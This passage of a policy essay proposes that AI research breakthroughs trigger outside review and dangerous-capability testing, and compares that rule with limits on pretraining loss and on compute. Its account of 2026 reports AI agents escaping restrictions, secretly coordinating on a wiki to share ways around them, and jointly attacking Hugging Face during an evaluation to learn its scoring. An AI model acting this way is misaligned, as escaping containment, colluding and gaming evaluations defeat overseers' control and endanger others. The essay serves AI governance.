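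A famous proof would be a bad tripwire by these criteria, because it isn't connected to any particular harm. But the criteria are strict because the precautions are expensive. Karnofsky writes that if quick, cheap measures can deal with a risk, companies can take them as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible. A breakthrough could therefore be a reasonable trigger for a cheap response, such as a new round of tests, but a poor trigger for a pause.

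### A rule in four steps

One possible rule, with illustrative deadlines, is:

1. Within three days of concluding that a result is probably correct, the company reports it to an outside assessor. The report covers the prompts, the number of attempts, the computing used, any human help, who can use the model, and when the company last tested this version for dangerous capabilities.
2. Within two more days, the assessor decides whether the result qualifies and which dangers it bears on. A result qualifies if specialists had tried and failed to get it for at least ten years, or if the company's own tests had suggested that the model couldn't produce it.
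3. Within 14 days of the report, the company reruns its dangerous-capability evaluations for those dangers. It gives the model as much computing on at least one hard task as the breakthrough took.
4. Until the assessor has seen the test results, the company doesn't give the model to new users, connect it to the internet or relax its monitoring. Research on the model continues, and the company can publish the result unless the result is itself harmful.

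The report should also describe the testers. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), a paper on the safety commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024, lists the information to share about them: which internal teams and outside bodies will evaluate a model, what resources they will have, and how many weeks or months they will get. With these details, an assessor could tell a serious test from a hurried one.

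An outsider should classify the result because the company has an interest in calling it routine. The outsider needs a definition that is easy to apply. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced a similar problem in defining which uses of computing improve AI capabilities. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would apply consistently and that would still work if companies relabelled their activities to avoid it. They also preferred including some harmless activities to missing important ones, which makes sense here too as long as reviews stay inexpensive.

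Fourteen days is enough for automated hacking tests but not for every evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Hong and colleagues studied a similar question in a laboratory trial that ran for eight weeks. For a biological discovery, the company could run quick tests within the deadline and let the assessor decide whether a longer trial is worthwhile.

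If the tests find nothing worrying, the restrictions end. If the model is near a capability threshold, the company's safety framework determines what happens next. For ambiguous results in AI research, Forethought suggests that the company give a few employees access to the model and run a randomized trial of how much it speeds up their work. If the company then decided to go ahead, it would reconsider the decision every month for six months.

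The unit distance proof would have qualified easily, because mathematicians had failed to settle the question since 1946 and OpenAI described the work as autonomous. The assessor would have learned how many Erdős problems the model attempted, a number OpenAI did not publish. Nobody can misuse the proof, so OpenAI could still have announced it on May 20, as it did. The assessor would probably have left out biology and ordered tests of hacking and AI research, since both can require a long chain of correct steps. If OpenAI had filed its report on the day of the announcement, the tests would have been due by June 3.

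The restrictions would have been a small burden on OpenAI because the model was unreleased. Nobody outside the company can say what the tests would have found, or whether OpenAI ran similar ones anyway. The public discussion was about other issues. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026), for example, reported on how the proof challenged the ways mathematicians check proofs, credit ideas and keep research open to everyone.

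### What false alarms would cost

Most reviews would find nothing. As an illustration, suppose 30 results a year set off a review and 3 of them come before a real danger, so 27 reviews are needless. Suppose also that a review costs $500,000 in staff time and computing, and that pausing a company's main training for two weeks costs $200 million.

| | Review after every result | Two-week pause after every result |
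|---|---|---|
| Cost of 27 false alarms | $13.5 million | $5.4 billion |
| Total cost of 30 responses | $15 million | $6 billion |
| Harm to avert per real danger to break even | $5 million | $2 billion |

The last row is the total cost divided by three, the number of real dangers. Suppose each missed danger has a 1% chance of leading to a $10 billion disaster, the lower of Karnofsky's two figures, so that the expected damage is $100 million. A review that averted a tenth of this damage would save $10 million, twice its cost per real danger. A pause that averted all of it would save $100 million, far less than its cost of $2 billion. With these numbers, reviewing every breakthrough is justified, but pausing after each one is not.

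The review also makes a pause easier to justify, because the company can avoid the 27 needless ones. If it paused only when tests had confirmed a danger, each pause would have to prevent $200 million in expected losses to be worthwhile. A pause that prevented a $10 billion disaster would meet that threshold if the danger had more than a 2% chance of causing the disaster. Without the review, the chance would have to be over 20%.

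People who fear much larger disasters will reach a different answer. Karnofsky notes that COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars. If a missed danger had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and even a pause after every breakthrough would pay for itself if it averted a fifth of that. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and its critics is about the size of this expected loss, and careful drafting of the rule won't settle it.

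The case for reviews is also weaker if companies' routine tests would have caught most of the dangers anyway. If they would have caught two of the three, the 30 reviews would have to avert $15 million of harm from the remaining one, and a saving of $10 million would no longer be enough. Frequent false alarms could also lead testers to treat the reviews as a formality. One way to limit the number of reviews is to require only one for each kind of result per model version. OpenAI's 372 October results would then have led to a few reviews at most.

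### How the rule would have done in 2026

The first big danger of the year was Claude Mythos's skill at hacking, and no famous theorem preceded it. Anthropic had discovered the ability by March, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name. In April, the company announced Project Glasswing, its effort to repair software before attackers caught up. The unit distance proof came in May, when the danger was already public.

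A rule that covered only theorems would have missed a better early sign, which came from ordinary programming. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. By March 5, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought her forecast was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

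The unit distance proof came shortly before the next dangerous incident, though the two are only loosely connected. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents at OpenAI began to escape their restrictions in May and soon reached the internet. In mid-June, agents that were only supposed to read the internet found a way to post on an obscure German wiki. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes about 18,000 posts in which agents asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. The activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, but the company acknowledged the incident publicly only after outside researchers discovered it.

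In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR and Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), an interview with one of the investigators, is subtitled "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

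A review of the unit distance model would have ended about two weeks before the wiki incident. It might have shown that OpenAI's models were becoming good at hacking, and it would have given an outsider reason to ask how well OpenAI was containing them. But nothing about the proof suggested that agents would cooperate to cheat on a test, and nobody has shown that the model behind the proof took part in the attack. The wiki incident was a much more specific warning, so a duty to report such incidents promptly would probably have done more good in July than any rule about theorems.

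The autumn's cryptography findings are the strongest argument for the rule. On October 5, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published the faster 3SUM algorithm, which grew out of a proof by an Anthropic model. A review starting that day would have ended on October 19, more than six weeks before the government warned about encryption.

However, the assessor would have had to classify the result correctly. In an October 9 update to *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results OpenAI had released that week, though he expected mathematicians to find uses for the ideas eventually. An assessor who asked only whether a new algorithm was itself dangerous would have dismissed the 3SUM result too, whereas asking what else the same model might do would have led the assessor to order a test on encryption.

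Even then, Anthropic might have learned nothing new from the review, since the company already tests its models on cryptography and may have found the weaknesses by then. The main benefit would have been that an outsider learned of the danger at about the same time as the companies. So mathematical results came too late to warn of Mythos, gave only a vague hint before the Hugging Face attack, and gave outsiders useful notice about encryption.

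### Limits based on training loss

Companies could limit the general progress that leads to surprising results, instead of waiting for such a result. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a version of this on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that companies should track how well their models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

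In pretraining, a model repeatedly guesses the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure its errors with the loss:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

A lower loss means better predictions. A related measure, perplexity, is e^loss. If the model gives the correct token a 50% probability every time, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as though the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

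OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until early 2026 and about 0.156 per year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would cross that range in about seven weeks at the new rate, compared with eleven months at the old one.

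Pachocki admits he doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and that companies may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone is a replacement for the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning, a method he expects to become less reliable.

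Such a limit has advantages over a rule about breakthroughs. A company can measure the loss of every model, whereas a breakthrough depends partly on which problems people happen to try. Researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, according to Anthropic's reply of December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve.

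But Kaplan also sees three drawbacks, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes. The loss leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Companies can change the loss by training differently or reformatting the evaluation. A limit on pretraining would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

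Kaplan's figures support the first point. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 while o3 scored 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly concludes from OpenAI's graph that most of the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 must have come from later stages of training, since the two models came out almost three years apart with little difference in loss.

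Comparisons between companies are difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 25%. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 4. If the word is two tokens with a probability of 50% each, the perplexity is 2, although the model is no better at predicting the word. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would be easy.

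Kaplan proposes supplementing loss with measures of overall capability, of how well models can evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Breakthroughs could be a useful addition. A surprising proof by a model with an unremarkable loss would suggest that reinforcement learning or another technique had added an ability that the limit didn't capture.

A limit on loss would also leave companies free to keep improving their methods, which *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists among the problems with the idea. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains that unused improvements would accumulate, so a company could advance very quickly once the limit ended, and anyone who stole them could use them at once. The analysis still favors the limit, because it would gain time and establish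 a standard that companies could later improve.

A third kind of general measure limits how companies use computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend no more than a fixed share of their computing power on improving capabilities, and that independent auditors verify how they use it. They estimate very roughly that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. None of these general measures requires anyone to work out what a theorem implies about hacking, but they burden companies much more than a two-week review would.

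### Objections

A company that expects a review may hide its results or avoid useful research. OpenAI's silence about the wiki incident shows that companies keep embarrassing information to themselves. Companies want publicity for famous theorems, but they could easily stay quiet about a faster way to train models. Evaluators who work inside the company would make results harder to hide. Secrecy would remain a problem even for them, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. METR kept the right to say publicly whether its findings depended on redacted material, and an assessor should have at least that right.

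In biology, the more serious worry is that companies will avoid useful research. If every promising drug candidate led to weeks of tests, a company might turn to less troublesome work, and patients would be worse off. Requiring tests only for results that specialists had sought for years would reduce the problem, as would letting the research continue during the tests.

Companies can also game the definition. They might add a small human hint to make a result look assisted, or publish a proof in several modest pieces. The proposed rule partly avoids the first trick, because a result can qualify even if people helped. The rule could also let the assessor order a review of anything that looks like evasion. Companies can game limits on loss too. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would assign zero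 probability to every correct token containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Direct tests of dangerous capabilities are better evidence than theorems, which is perhaps the best objection to this rule. It is also why a breakthrough leads only to tests under the rule. But the tests have weaknesses too. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were warning that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A breakthrough can show testers that their tests are out of date and how much computing they should use. The rule would add very little if a company already ran difficult tests continuously and gave its models plenty of computing.

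A final objection is that rivals may not stop. Karnofsky concedes that voluntary promises are unlikely to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and that uneven enforcement could put the most responsible companies at a disadvantage. He suggests escape clauses, which let a company abandon its commitment if a rival that hasn't made one is close to building a more capable model. The objection is strong against a long pause or a limit on training, but much weaker against a review that lets research continue, because the review delays wider release of the model by at most two weeks.

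People may also write a rule and then ignore it. The essay *retroactive if then commitments* imagines promises someone might have made in 2020, such as a pause if AI showed deceptive behavior. It argues that AI has now done, or nearly done, everything on such a list, and that companies should take the precautions they would have promised then. A company could fairly answer that people in 2020 knew less about which signs mattered, but that answer would excuse ignoring almost any old promise. A rule therefore needs a default that takes effect without a new decision. Under the four steps above, the restrictions stay in place until the assessor has seen the test results, so a company that does nothing can't widen access to the model.
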